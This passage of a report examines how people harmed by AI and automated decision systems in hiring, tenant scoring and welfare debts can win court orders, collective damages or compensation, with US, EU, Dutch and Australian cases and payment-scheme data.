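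The hiring claim best shows why an order is easier to win than damages. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, and a biased model screens out 200 older applicants. Even if all ten jobs should have gone to people in that group, the other 190 lost no wages. To award lost pay, a court would have to work out who the ten were. An order to stop using the model gives all 200 a fair chance next time without anyone having to rank them.

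American law reflects this difference. In *Dukes*, all nine justices agreed that the women couldn't add back-pay claims to a class seeking an order under Rule 23(b)(2), because Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each woman's claim. In the Workday case, Lin noted that applicants seeking an order need to show only that they couldn't compete on equal terms and intend to apply again. They don't have to prove they were qualified, though they might have to for damages. She suggested that a trial could decide liability and any order for the whole group before turning to each person's damages.

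### The SafeRent settlement

*Louis v. SafeRent* ended with a payment and limits on the software. SafeRent sells landlords a score that is meant to predict whether an applicant will be a good tenant, and hasn't made the full formula public. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, so a public programme would pay much of her rent. She scored 324, below the 443 the landlord wanted, and didn't get the flat. She and others sued in 2022, alleging that the score relied on credit history, ignored the vouchers and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge let fair housing claims against it continue.

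The court approved a settlement of $2.275 million, including lawyers' fees, in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, it may not score applicants who use vouchers unless an independent organisation that the plaintiffs accept has validated the score. This limit applies nationwide and should last until about the end of 2029, while the payments went only to people in Massachusetts.

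The limit was probably worth more to voucher holders than the money. It also avoids a long argument about how to correct the formula, because landlords have to judge these applicants without a score. But the settlement is a weak precedent for other claimants. The judge approved the class for a settlement that both sides wanted, so SafeRent never made the arguments that Workday is making now.

### Lloyd v Google and uniform damages

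Another way to avoid proving each person's loss is to claim the same modest sum for everyone. Richard Lloyd, a British consumer campaigner, tried this for more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly bypassed the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser in 2011 and 2012 to track them for advertising. Lloyd used an English procedure that lets one person sue for everyone with the "same interest", without their having to join. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total, for loss of control over their data.

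The UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Under the Data Protection Act 1998, people could get compensation only if the breach had caused them financial loss or distress, and losing control of data was neither. Lord Leggatt added that the claim would have failed even without this rule. Google might have tracked one person for months and another on a single visit to a website. Without evidence about each class member, Lloyd could claim only for the harm that even the least-tracked member had suffered, which was too trivial to compensate.

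Leggatt thought Lloyd could have sought a declaration that Google broke the law, after which people could have claimed damages individually. This is much like Lin's suggestion for a two-stage trial. But a declaration produces no money, so the investors who pay for such cases in return for a share of the damages have little reason to fund a claim for one.

Google's tracking wasn't an AI decision system, and the judgment is less of a problem for people like the Robodebt recipients, whose financial losses were on record. It matters more to people who know only that a company misused their data, perhaps to train a model. In 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose hospital records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind for a kidney-care app. Again, the claimant couldn't show that every patient had suffered more than trivial harm.

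### Arbitration clauses

Many American companies' terms require customers or workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time, and to give up class actions. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011 in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*. The dispute was over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone the company had advertised as free, an amount hardly anyone would go to arbitration over. In 2018 the Court also upheld such clauses in employees' contracts.

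These clauses are most dangerous to people who have a contract with the deployer, such as a bank's customers or a delivery company's couriers. People claiming public benefits usually have no such contract, and a tenant may have none with the company that scored them. A company must also give fair notice of its terms. Bot Mutiny reported that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a dispute over Grok chatbot subscriptions because the sign-up page hadn't displayed the terms conspicuously enough.

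Claimants sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, since the company often has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers after it had declined to pay the fees. Mass filings can force a company to negotiate, but they help only people who have found a lawyer and filed a claim.

### Suing a state, and suing in time

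The US Constitution also protects state agencies, generally preventing people from suing them for damages in federal court unless the state consents or Congress has validly allowed it. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), a class of elderly and disabled people showed that Illinois was processing their benefit applications too slowly. The Supreme Court held that a federal court could order officials to obey the law in future, but couldn't make the state pay the benefits it had wrongly withheld. That helps explain why the Tennessee plaintiffs didn't ask for damages. State courts may allow damages, as Michigan's eventually did over MiDAS. A private vendor usually can't rely on the state's immunity, so it may be the only defendant that a federal court can order to pay.

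Short deadlines are especially hard on people who don't know that software caused their problem. An American job applicant generally has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a discrimination charge with the federal employment regulator. Someone rejected on 1 February 2026 would have until 28 November at the latest. If researchers expose the bias in 2027, that applicant may be too late to file a charge.

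A class action normally pauses the filing deadline for everyone in the proposed class until the judge rules on certification. If the judge denies certification, class members can still sue individually, but the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that they can't use the extra time to start another class action. Opt-in cases can give people who join later less protection. In August 2025, Judge Lin left open whether Mobley's filing date would protect everyone who joined the Workday case later.

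### Settling before the evidence is out

Defendants often settle after a judge has refused to dismiss the case but before anyone has tested the system in court. Class members then give up their claims without knowing how strong those claims were. In Australia, the first Robodebt settlement came before the public inquiry, and the case had to be reopened.

An early settlement can still be a good deal for class members. If Lin accepts Workday's arguments in March, more than 15,000 people will have to pursue their age claims separately, and most of them probably won't. A judge who reviews a settlement should at least ask how many people the system affected and, in private if necessary, what the defendant's own tests found. The agreement could also let members reopen the case if the defendant turns out to have withheld important evidence, since otherwise a company that knows its system is badly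 flawed has a strong incentive to settle early.

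## Collective actions in Europe and the people they leave out

The European Union has several laws that let an organisation sue on behalf of a group, rather than a single class action. One protects consumers, another protects people whose personal data a company uses, and national laws add their own rules. Someone harmed by an AI decision system may be covered by several of these laws or by none.

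Suppose a Dutch recruitment agency ranks 60,000 job applicants with a learned model. The agency trained it on records of past employees, and the model treats gaps in a CV and a long commute as signs that someone will quit within a year. It puts 20,000 applicants at the bottom of the list, where recruiters rarely look. Many of them had stopped work because of illness or to raise children. Of the 20,000, 16,000 live in the Netherlands and 4,000 in Belgium or Germany, and none of them knows about the prediction. These are the main routes by which an organisation might sue for them:

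| Route | Who can sue | Do people have to join? | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Actions Directive | A body that a member state has approved to act for consumers | Not for an order to stop. For money, each country chooses, but people living abroad must join | An order to stop, compensation, refunds |
| GDPR, Article 80(1) | A non-profit body active in data protection | Yes, each person must authorise it | Orders, and compensation where national law allows |
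| GDPR, Article 80(2) | The same kind of body, in countries that permit it | No | An order to stop, but probably not compensation |
| WAMCA, a Dutch law | A non-profit foundation or association that represents the group | Not if they live in the Netherlands. Others usually must | An order, a declaration or damages |

### A directive for consumers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive, has applied since June 2023. It requires every member state to let approved organisations, known as qualified entities, sue businesses that break any of the EU laws listed in its annex. Most of these organisations are consumer associations. The annex includes the GDPR and rules on consumer credit, and the amendment in the European Commission's *Article 110* adds the AI Act.

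An association can fairly easily seek an order to stop a practice. It doesn't need anyone's permission or have to prove that anyone lost money or that the business was careless. The case also pauses the deadline for consumers' own claims, so fewer people should be shut out for missing it, as most of those wronged in Michigan were.

Compensation is harder to get. In Germany consumers have to sign up to a register, and in France they join after a court has found the business liable. The association must present the evidence it can reasonably obtain, and the court can then order the business to disclose more.

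A customer whom a bank's scoring model turned down for a loan would fit the directive well, but the job applicants would not. A consumer is someone acting outside their "trade, business, craft or profession", and looking for work is hard to describe that way. People who had signed up to a jobs website could argue that they were consumers of the website, but this might not help them against an employer.

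Transformative Private Law, an academic blog, points out that workers, students and welfare claimants have the same problem. Welfare claimants face a further obstacle because the defendant must be a trader, and an agency recovering benefits is unlikely to count as one. If Robodebt had happened in Europe, its victims probably could not have used the directive.

Even consumers need to show that the business broke a rule already in force. The Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's duties for credit and hiring systems.

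### Suing over personal data

The GDPR protects "data subjects", identifiable people whose personal data someone processes. The job applicants qualify because the agency holds their names and CVs. The prediction that a named applicant will quit is personal data too, even if it's wrong.

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Article 80 lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf, and to claim compensation if national law allows it. Member states can also let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation.

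In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the federation of German consumer organisations could sue Meta without users' authorisation. The federation objected to the way Facebook asked users of free games to agree to share their data. The Court held that national law could allow the case, and that the federation didn't have to identify a particular user whose rights Meta had violated, as long as the practice could affect identifiable people's rights.

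In a country with a suitable law, an association could therefore challenge the agency's ranking without finding any applicants to represent. But the German federation was not seeking compensation, and the GDPR's preamble says that a body may not be allowed to claim it without people's authorisation. To seek compensation, the association would have to tell thousands of applicants about a prediction they had never heard of. If 2 per cent of the 20,000 applicants authorised the association, it would represent 400 people.

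### Damage without financial loss

Few of the applicants could prove that the ranking kept them from getting a job, so they would mainly have to claim for non-material damage, such as distress. The Court of Justice has interpreted non-material damage broadly but still requires people to prove it.

In September 2025 the Court ruled on a case against Quirin Privatbank, which had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. The applicant feared that the recipient, who worked in the same industry, would pass it on. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, the applicant also felt humiliated that someone else knew the negotiations had failed. The Court accepted that worry and annoyance can count as damage. Reed Smith notes that the claimant still has to prove these feelings, and that a serious breach doesn't by itself justify a larger award,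 because awards are meant to compensate, not punish.

A March 2026 judgment, *Brillen Rottler*, repeated that damage under the GDPR does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Losing control of personal data can be damage even if nobody misuses the data, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. But *Access, Abuse, Damages*, a summary by the law firm E+H, stresses that a breach of the GDPR is not enough, and that the person must show actual damage caused by the breach.

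Having no minimum makes mass claims attractive, because small sums add up. In January 2025 the EU's General Court awarded one person €400 after the European Commission unlawfully transferred their data to the United States, according to a review of the year's cases on Mondaq. The case went to appeal, and the award is only a rough guide to what others might get. At €400 each, the 400 applicants who authorised a claim would receive a total of €160,000, which might not pay for the lawsuit, while all 20,000 applicants would receive a total of €8 million.

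The need to prove damage can limit collective actions. Richard Lloyd's claim against Google failed in Britain partly because the older data protection law there didn't compensate people for loss of control alone. EU law is more favourable to claimants on that point, but whoever brings the claim still has to show that each member of the group suffered damage. That is easier after a leak, when everyone has lost control of the same information in the same way, than when each person has to describe their own anxiety.

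The job applicants gave the agency their CVs voluntarily, so it is less obvious that they lost control of anything. They also can't have worried about a prediction they didn't know existed, although they may be angry when they find out. A company that profiles people secretly could therefore face weaker claims for distress than one that sends a single careless message.

*Brillen Rottler* also affects how people collect evidence. A man had signed up for an optician's newsletter and, 13 days later, asked for a copy of his data. The CJEU's *Press Release No 38/26* (2026) explains that a company can refuse such a request as abusive if the person made it solely to claim compensation later. The applicants have a better reason to ask, because they want to know why nobody interviewed them. An association that organises hundreds of requests should still make this purpose clear, since a company may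 otherwise accuse it of using them only to create grounds for a lawsuit.

### The Dutch opt-out action

The Netherlands has gone further than most of Europe. Its Act on Redress of Mass Damages in Collective Action (WAMCA), which took effect in 2020, lets a foundation claim damages for everyone in a group who lives in the country and doesn't opt out. Members of the group don't have to be consumers. The foundation must be non-profit and properly run, and must show that it represents the people it is suing for. The case also needs a close enough connection with the Netherlands.

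The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, has used this law against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce. It alleges that they built advertising profiles of about ten million Dutch internet users without valid consent. As evidence of support, the foundation cited clicks on a "like" button on its website and backing from civil society groups. A court of appeal accepted this in 2024. Clicking a button is weak evidence that someone wants to sue, but a stricter test could prevent foundations from representing people who have only just learned that a company profiled them.

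It isn't settled whether the GDPR allows opt-out claims for damages. According to Transformative Private Law, Article 80 and the Meta ruling forbid compensation claims without people's authorisation. If that is right, a Dutch foundation could still ask a court to stop unlawful profiling, but it would have trouble getting money for people who hadn't signed up.

If the claim is allowed, WAMCA is easily the best route for the job applicants. A foundation could sue on behalf of the 16,000 applicants in the Netherlands without finding them first. At €400 each, their claims would be worth €6.4 million. The 4,000 in Belgium and Germany would normally have to opt in, so two applicants with the same ranking could get different results because they live in different countries.

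A Dutch court can also divide a group into categories by the type and seriousness of their losses. It might separate applicants no recruiter looked at from those who got an interview despite a low score. This avoids a hearing for every applicant, but the foundation still needs evidence that the people in each category suffered damage. The agency's logs should show which category each applicant belongs in. If it kept no logs, sorting 16,000 people could be nearly as much work as hearing their cases individually.

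### Groups that a model creates

The AI Act refers repeatedly to "persons or groups of persons", mostly in rules about assessing and reducing risk, but it gives groups no right to sue. It relies on other laws for that, mainly the Representative Actions Directive, which covers only consumers. Anyone else needs a different legal basis for a collective action.

Transformative Private Law distinguishes between organised groups, such as an association or a minority community; vulnerable groups that the law singles out, such as children; and inferred groups that a model creates. The 20,000 applicants who the agency's model predicts will quit are an inferred group. They have no organisation and nothing obvious in common, and someone could leave the group by moving closer to work. The agency may not have a name for the group if the model produces only a score.

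The most common difficulty is that members of an affected group don't know they belong to it. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". A trade union can organise its members because they know they are members, whereas the applicants would first have to find one another.

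More rarely, a system affects people without processing any data about them as individuals. Suppose a retailer uses anonymous sales figures to predict which neighbourhoods will be unprofitable, then stops delivering there. Residents lose the service, but the retailer may hold no data about most of them. Residents it holds no data about aren't data subjects, so the GDPR doesn't help them.

Rules on standing are only part of the problem. If no law forbids the retailer from withdrawing its vans, an association with permission to sue would still lose. The gap is clearest where a company has broken a law but nobody suitable can bring the case. This can happen, for example, when an employer uses a high-risk ranking system in breach of the AI Act, because the people affected are workers rather than consumers.

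Discrimination law fills part of this gap. If the model ranks women lower because they more often have gaps in their CVs, EU law on sex discrimination may apply. Some national laws let an equality body sue without a named victim, as a Belgian body did in a case that reached the Court of Justice in 2008. But discrimination law doesn't cover a model that penalises people for a long commute, unless the penalty falls mainly on a protected group.

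### Complaints, a withdrawn directive and a treaty

People who can't sue can still complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the AI Act. Article 85 gives this right to any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be a consumer or a victim, so a union could complain about the recruitment agency on the applicants' behalf. The authority must take the complaint into account and can order a company to correct or withdraw its system. However, it can't award the applicants compensation, and Article 85 doesn't guarantee an investigation.

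The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to claim damages. One of the hardest things to prove is that a company's carelessness affected what its system did. If an applicant showed that the agency had broken a relevant duty, that the breach had probably influenced the ranking and that the ranking had caused damage, the court could have presumed that the breach did influence the ranking. The agency could then have tried to disprove this. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage.

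The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The announcement came just after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI rules in Paris, but the proposal was already in difficulty. In May, Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

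Groups lost less than it might seem. The proposal would have allowed representative actions for these damages claims, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Liability Directive AILD-Art.6*, but only under the existing consumer directive. The job applicants' case would have been easier to prove, but nobody could have brought it for them under that directive. The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't replace what they lost.

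The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies when the use of AI violates human rights. They must document relevant details about a system, give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which might include human review of the decision.

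The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says these duties apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights, and each country decides which systems those are. It mentions complaints by public interest organisations, but only "in some situations" and in accordance with national law, so a country could ratify the treaty without giving groups any new right to sue.

The treaty is also not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified, in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to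 private companies through the AI Act, so applicants with a complaint against a private recruitment agency would still have to rely on Article 85.

### Whether more groups should be able to sue

The main reason to widen standing is that the people most affected by a hidden ranking are often the least likely to sue. An association can spread the cost of expert evidence over thousands of people. If associations can't sue, a company may find it cheaper to leave a fault alone than to fix it. It is also hard to justify protecting people when a model refuses them a loan but not when a similar model refuses them a job.

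Transformative Private Law proposes making more use of opt-out actions, accepting digital expressions of support, and sorting claimants into categories to calculate damages. These changes would help data subjects and consumers most. To reach job applicants across the EU, lawmakers would also have to let unions and similar bodies sue over breaches of the AI Act.

Businesses worry about abusive claims, and *Brillen Rottler* suggests they have some reason to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes a practice known as "GDPR hopping", in which people hand over their data to create a claim. The Court held that someone who does this can't recover for the resulting loss of control, because their own conduct caused it. The ruling deals fairly well with professional claimants, but not with the size of mass claims. At €400 for each of ten million internet users, a claim would be worth €4 billion,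 and a company might settle a weak case to avoid even a small chance of losing that much.

Deployers also have to pay lawyers and experts before anyone knows whether a claim has merit. A small employer that bought its hiring software may be unable to explain the model, yet still have to defend it. If a public agency loses, taxpayers pay. Some deployers might respond by abandoning a system that makes fewer mistakes than their staff did.

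The Representative Actions Directive has several safeguards. Courts must be able to dismiss obviously unfounded cases early, and the losing side normally pays the winner's costs. Associations have to disclose who is funding a claim for compensation, and a funder can't back a claim against its own competitor. These rules should discourage bad cases, but they also discourage good ones, because a consumer association with a small budget may not risk having to pay a large company's lawyers, even if it thinks it will probably win.

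The argument for letting more organisations seek court orders is much stronger than the argument for opt-out damages. An order to stop an unlawful ranking produces no money for a litigation funder to share, so there is little reason to reserve such orders for consumers. Opt-out damages actions make most sense when the deployer's records identify the group and its members suffered similar harm.

The Commission has to evaluate the Representative Actions Directive, including which laws and people it covers, but no earlier than 26 June 2028. By the same date it must assess whether a European ombudsman should handle cross-border actions. Neither review obliges it to propose extending the directive to workers or benefit claimants.

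## Finding the people harmed

A judgment or settlement can entitle thousands of people to money even when no one knows where they all are. The deployer can use its own records to pay them automatically, or someone can send them a notice inviting them to file a claim. The cheapest option is to announce the scheme and wait for people to come forward.

| Method | What it needs | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
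| Pay automatically | A log of the faulty decisions, and a current bank account or other way to pay each person | People missing from the log, people whose accounts have closed, and losses that the records don't show |
| Send a notice and ask for a claim | The same log and current addresses. Claimants supply their own payment details | People who have moved, and people who don't open, understand or trust the notice |
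| Wait for people to come forward | Publicity and somewhere to apply | Most people who don't know that a system wronged them |

Automatic payment can work on a very large scale. In January 2025, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, compensated almost 600,000 former students who had studied while the state offered loans instead of basic grants. It paid them or reduced their debts, according to the covering letter to the education ministry's *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). But a badly written eligibility rule also included students who had borrowed only for tuition fees. A document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, put the overpayments at €6.6 million across 8,590 people, or about 1.4 per cent of recipients. Administrators of automatic schemes should first test the payment rule on a sample of files, because a mistake in it will affect thousands of people.

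### How many people registered for the Robodebt settlement

The second Robodebt settlement required people to register for payment. In November 2025 Services Australia, the renamed department, notified them by post, email, text message or the government's online inbox. They had until 6 March 2026 to register online, on paper or by phone with Gordon Legal, the law firm that had brought the class action. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, anyone who did nothing would receive no payment and still lose the right to sue.

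Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reported that about 125,000 people had registered, while the Federal Court of Australia put the number at about 116,000. The court also accepted forms up to ten weeks late, which may explain the difference, but it didn't say how many late forms it accepted.

The court let 531 people rejoin the case after they had opted out. Of these, 386 had registered and applied to rejoin. The other 145 had tried to register but had not made the separate application to rejoin, and a stricter judge could have excluded them for that.

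The response rate depends on how many people could have claimed. The class had about 648,000 members (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*), but only about 433,000 had a debt based on averaging. Most of the other 215,000 or so should be in the settlement's Category 4, whose members are bound by the settlement but receive no money from it. They had answered the department's letter with details of their income, and the department had used those details to calculate a debt.

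One objector thought this unfair because Category 4 members had "done nothing wrong". They had suffered some of the same worry, but their debts didn't rest on the unlawful calculation. The 433,000 people the settlement was meant to pay are the better denominator for measuring how well it found them. On that basis, 29 per cent registered, compared with 19 per cent of the whole class. The true figure may be slightly lower, because some of the 125,000 who registered may have no valid claim, and others may be bereaved relatives, whom the settlement added as a new group. The judge, Jonathan Beach, put the registration rate at about 34.4 per cent, but he didn't say what it was a percentage of, and it fits neither total.

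The number of people who finally get paid depends on three shares:

people paid = people harmed × share reached × share who respond × share accepted

Only the combined effect of reaching people and getting a response is known here, about 29 per cent. Suppose the notices reached 85 per cent of the 433,000, 34 per cent of those registered, and the administrator accepts 90 per cent of them:

433,000 × 0.85 × 0.34 × 0.90 ≈ 113,000

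Payments would reach 26 per cent of the people with unlawful debts. Better address tracing that reached 95 per cent would add about 13,000 payments, even if the hardest people to find responded as readily as everyone else. Raising the response rate from 34 to 50 per cent would add about 53,000.

Beach agreed with the independent lawyers who advised him on the settlement that the rate was "neither impressively high nor troublingly low". The case had been in the news for years, which should have helped, but many members struggle with official forms. Their assessment seems too generous, because the same government had already shown it could pay most of these people without asking them to register.

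### Paying from the agency's records

The first settlement, approved in 2021, didn't require people to register. Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2021) explains how the agency would sort people by the type of debt in its files and calculate what it owed them. An independent assurer would check a random sample of the results. The agency would pay people who still received benefits through the account it already used for them. Those who had given bank details for an earlier refund wouldn't have to give them again.

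The agency had to trace only the remaining people. If a letter came back or someone didn't open an online message, staff would look for a newer address in other government databases and ask the debt collectors the agency had used. They would phone before writing to a new address. Anyone who still hadn't responded would get a text message in week 11 and another in week 12, while announcements ran on radio and social media. People who hadn't given payment details by week 22 would get nothing.

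The refunds of the debts themselves, which also relied mostly on the agency's records, are the best evidence for this approach. They returned about 99 per cent of the money the government had recovered, based on the public inquiry's total for repayments and the court's total for recoveries. The percentage of people repaid may be different, but it's hard to imagine a registration scheme returning nearly as much.

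Beach accepted registration because the new settlement was more complicated. Some claims did require it, because Services Australia can tell from its files that someone repaid A$2,000, but not that the debt caused a psychiatric illness. However, people who had repaid unlawful debts could choose a fixed payment without proving any loss, and the agency had already identified them for the first settlement. It could have paid them a basic sum automatically and asked for claims only from those who wanted more.

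Money was probably the obstacle to paying everyone. About 394,000 people were due a payment in 2021, according to the Federal Court of Australia. Giving each of them the new fixed payment of A$1,750 would have cost about A$690 million, and only A$475 million was available. The people who registered could get A$1,750 partly because most of the 394,000 did not register.

The government also gets back any compensation money left at the end. In the first settlement, the agency had to divide the whole sum among the people it could pay, so it saved nothing by failing to find someone. The first settlement's rule is better, at least when the defendant sends the notices or supplies the addresses, because a defendant that keeps unclaimed money has less reason to look hard for the people it owes.

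### The Dutch student grant checks

DUO's checks on student grants led to a larger experiment in repaying people who had never complained. Dutch students who live away from their parents get a higher grant, and some claim it while living at home. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, explains how DUO looked for them:

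1. Software gave every recipient risk points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, then sorted them into six risk categories.
2. DUO's staff went through the list and chose students for a home visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or made enquiries in the neighbourhood.
4. DUO decided whether to take back the extra grant, sometimes with a fine.

This was rule-based software, and people made the later decisions. The rules didn't mention ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be labelled high risk, and staff picked them for home visits six times as often. Algorithm Audit, the organisation that analysed the data, found no sign that individual officials had deliberately caused these disparities. The instructions to staff may have contributed to them, for example by excluding student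 residences from visits.

This is indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. DUO couldn't give one. Random samples of students from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and level of education were poor predictors of misuse. Distance predicted misuse somewhat, but only at certain distances and only among students in higher education.

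Journalists from several Dutch news organisations exposed the pattern in 2023, as Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* recounts. The minister stopped the selection that June, and DUO switched to random checks. In March 2024 the government admitted indirect discrimination and apologised.

By that November, students had sent DUO just 23 requests to reopen closed cases, and about 80 other cases were still pending. If the government had waited for students to come forward, it would have dealt with about 1 per cent of the roughly 10,000 people DUO had penalised.

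It decided instead to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023. A court had ruled in October 2024 that DUO couldn't use evidence from a home visit because the selection had been discriminatory. The same objection applied to all the other visits, and DUO could no longer establish where a student had been living in, say, 2015. The minister therefore expected to lose every case, and thought it would be cheaper to reverse all the decisions at once than to wait for requests.

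Students who really had cheated therefore get their money back too. The minister acknowledged that this was undesirable. But excluding them would have meant relying on the unlawful evidence and making honest students prove their old living arrangements again.

The government set aside €61 million, with €47 million for reversing the decisions (about €4,700 per person) and €14 million for administration. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, described the 10,000 as students with a migration background, but the ministry's figure covers everyone DUO penalised under the old process, whatever their background.

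Repaying the students has taken longer than deciding to repay them. Officials advised the minister to let DUO deal with the pending requests in January and February 2025, according to the Ministerie van OCW's *Herzieningsverzoeken controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2025). The Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) dates the first repayments to September 2025, ten months after the decision to repay everyone. DUO spent the summer before those first repayments examining all 10,000 files. Some students were behind on their student loans, others had already won part of their money back, and some had no current contact details. DUO started with the simplest files, and the June 2026 report doesn't give the number of people repaid. The ministry expects DUO to finish in 2028.

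A separate scheme compensates people for other harm. In an April 2026 letter, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW), the minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm its decisions had caused. DUO will offer €500 to each of about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of the 10,000 who had a penalty, and they can ask for an individual assessment instead. Neither group needs to apply, but people do have to accept the offer, so some will probably still miss out.

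Up to 4,000 more people had visits during pilots between 2009 and 2012. DUO's records are too poor for it to write to these people, so they have to notice an announcement on its website and get in touch. Judging by the 23 requests before the government's decision, very few will. It would be worth searching old payment files and the outside firms' invoices for names before DUO gives up on contacting them directly.

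The compensation scheme should cost about €80 million and finish in 2030. About half of the money is for running it. Paying people without requiring them to file claims saves them effort, but the agency then has to check old files instead of them.

### Claim rates in other settlements

*Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a US Federal Trade Commission study of 149 consumer class action settlements, is still a useful guide to how many people claim. Among settlements that required a claim, the median claims rate was 9 per cent, but the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4 per cent.

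The weighted figure is lower because the largest settlements tended to have the lowest claim rates. Suppose one settlement notifies 10,000 people and 20 per cent claim, while another notifies a million and 3 per cent claim. The simple average is 11.5 per cent, but only 3.2 per cent of all those notified have claimed. When a system has wronged hundreds of thousands of people, the weighted figure is the better guide to how few may claim.

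A more recent case did much better. In 2021 a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, which used a machine-learning model to recognise users' faces without the consent that Illinois law requires. Nearly 1.6 million people claimed, about 22 per cent of the class. Few deployers can reach the people they have wronged as directly as Facebook, which could notify users on its own service as well as by email. The claim form was also short, and each claimant could expect more than $300.

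Robodebt's 29 per cent is higher than these figures, but the cases aren't quite comparable. Most American consumers in such settlements have lost a few dollars on a product. The Robodebt recipients had received debt letters from their own government, and many had been following the case for years. Slovenia's compensation scheme for erased residents, which also addressed a serious wrong, got a similar response.

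### Why people don't respond

When a letter offering compensation comes from the agency that falsely accused them, some people won't open it, and others will suspect a trick or a scam. The Robodebt notice sensibly told people to put their questions to Gordon Legal rather than to the agency. In the Netherlands, former students doubted that DUO would judge their claims fairly. The ministry kept DUO in charge because it could handle repayment and compensation together, but set aside €4 million for independent legal help. The minister had earlier written to about 5,000 students to apologise and invite them to talk to officials, and only 83 came.

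People on benefits may also fear that accepting money will get them into trouble again. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says they needn't report the payment as income, but must report changes in their bank balances and assets, which could affect their benefits. Someone who once received a false debt over misreported income might reasonably decide that A$1,000 isn't worth the risk. The government could remove this worry by ignoring the compensation completely when calculating benefits and saying so in the first paragraph of the letter.

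When someone has died, their family may not know about the debt. The Robodebt settlement lets estates claim, but the applicant must prove they have authority to act for the dead person. Relatives who never went through probate may not have the right document. For small payments, an administrator could accept a death certificate and a signed declaration.

People who have moved abroad can be hard to reach and to pay, because their address is out of date, their old phone number doesn't work and their local bank account may be closed. A scheme can miss them even if it doesn't require them to file a claim. Tax and immigration records may help to trace them, and the administrator should be willing to pay into a foreign account.

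There is little evidence on which measures work best. The trade commission found that campaigns relying on email had lower claim rates than those that sent claim forms by post. Text reminders, phone registration and address tracing may help, but neither Services Australia nor the Dutch ministry has published figures on how much each one helped.

An administrator could cheaply test which notice gets more responses before sending the main batch. Suppose it picks 4,000 people at random and sends half of them a long legal notice and the other half a one-page letter with a form already filled in. If 20 per cent respond to the long notice and 25 per cent to the short letter, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the same difference held for the other 429,000 people in a scheme the size of Robodebt, the short letter would bring in about 21,000 more claims.

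## Setting the payments

Once an administrator has a list of the people harmed, it must decide how much to pay each person. It can pay everyone the same fixed sum, or work out each person's loss from their own evidence. A tariff is a middle option that sets a sum for each category of harm. It might set one amount for a false debt and a larger one for a false debt that led to an eviction.

| Method | Speed | Cost to run | Accuracy | What claimants have to do |
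|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | Weeks or months | Low | Poor for anyone with an unusually large loss | Little or nothing |
| Tariff | Slower, because someone has to sort people into categories | Low if the deployer's records do the sorting, otherwise moderate | Better, if the categories follow real losses | Sometimes prove which category they belong in |
| Individual assessment | Often years | High | Best for people who kept evidence | Find old records, describe what happened and perhaps see a doctor |

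Individual assessment is less accurate than it looks, because someone who kept payslips and saw a doctor can prove more than someone who suffered just as much but did neither.

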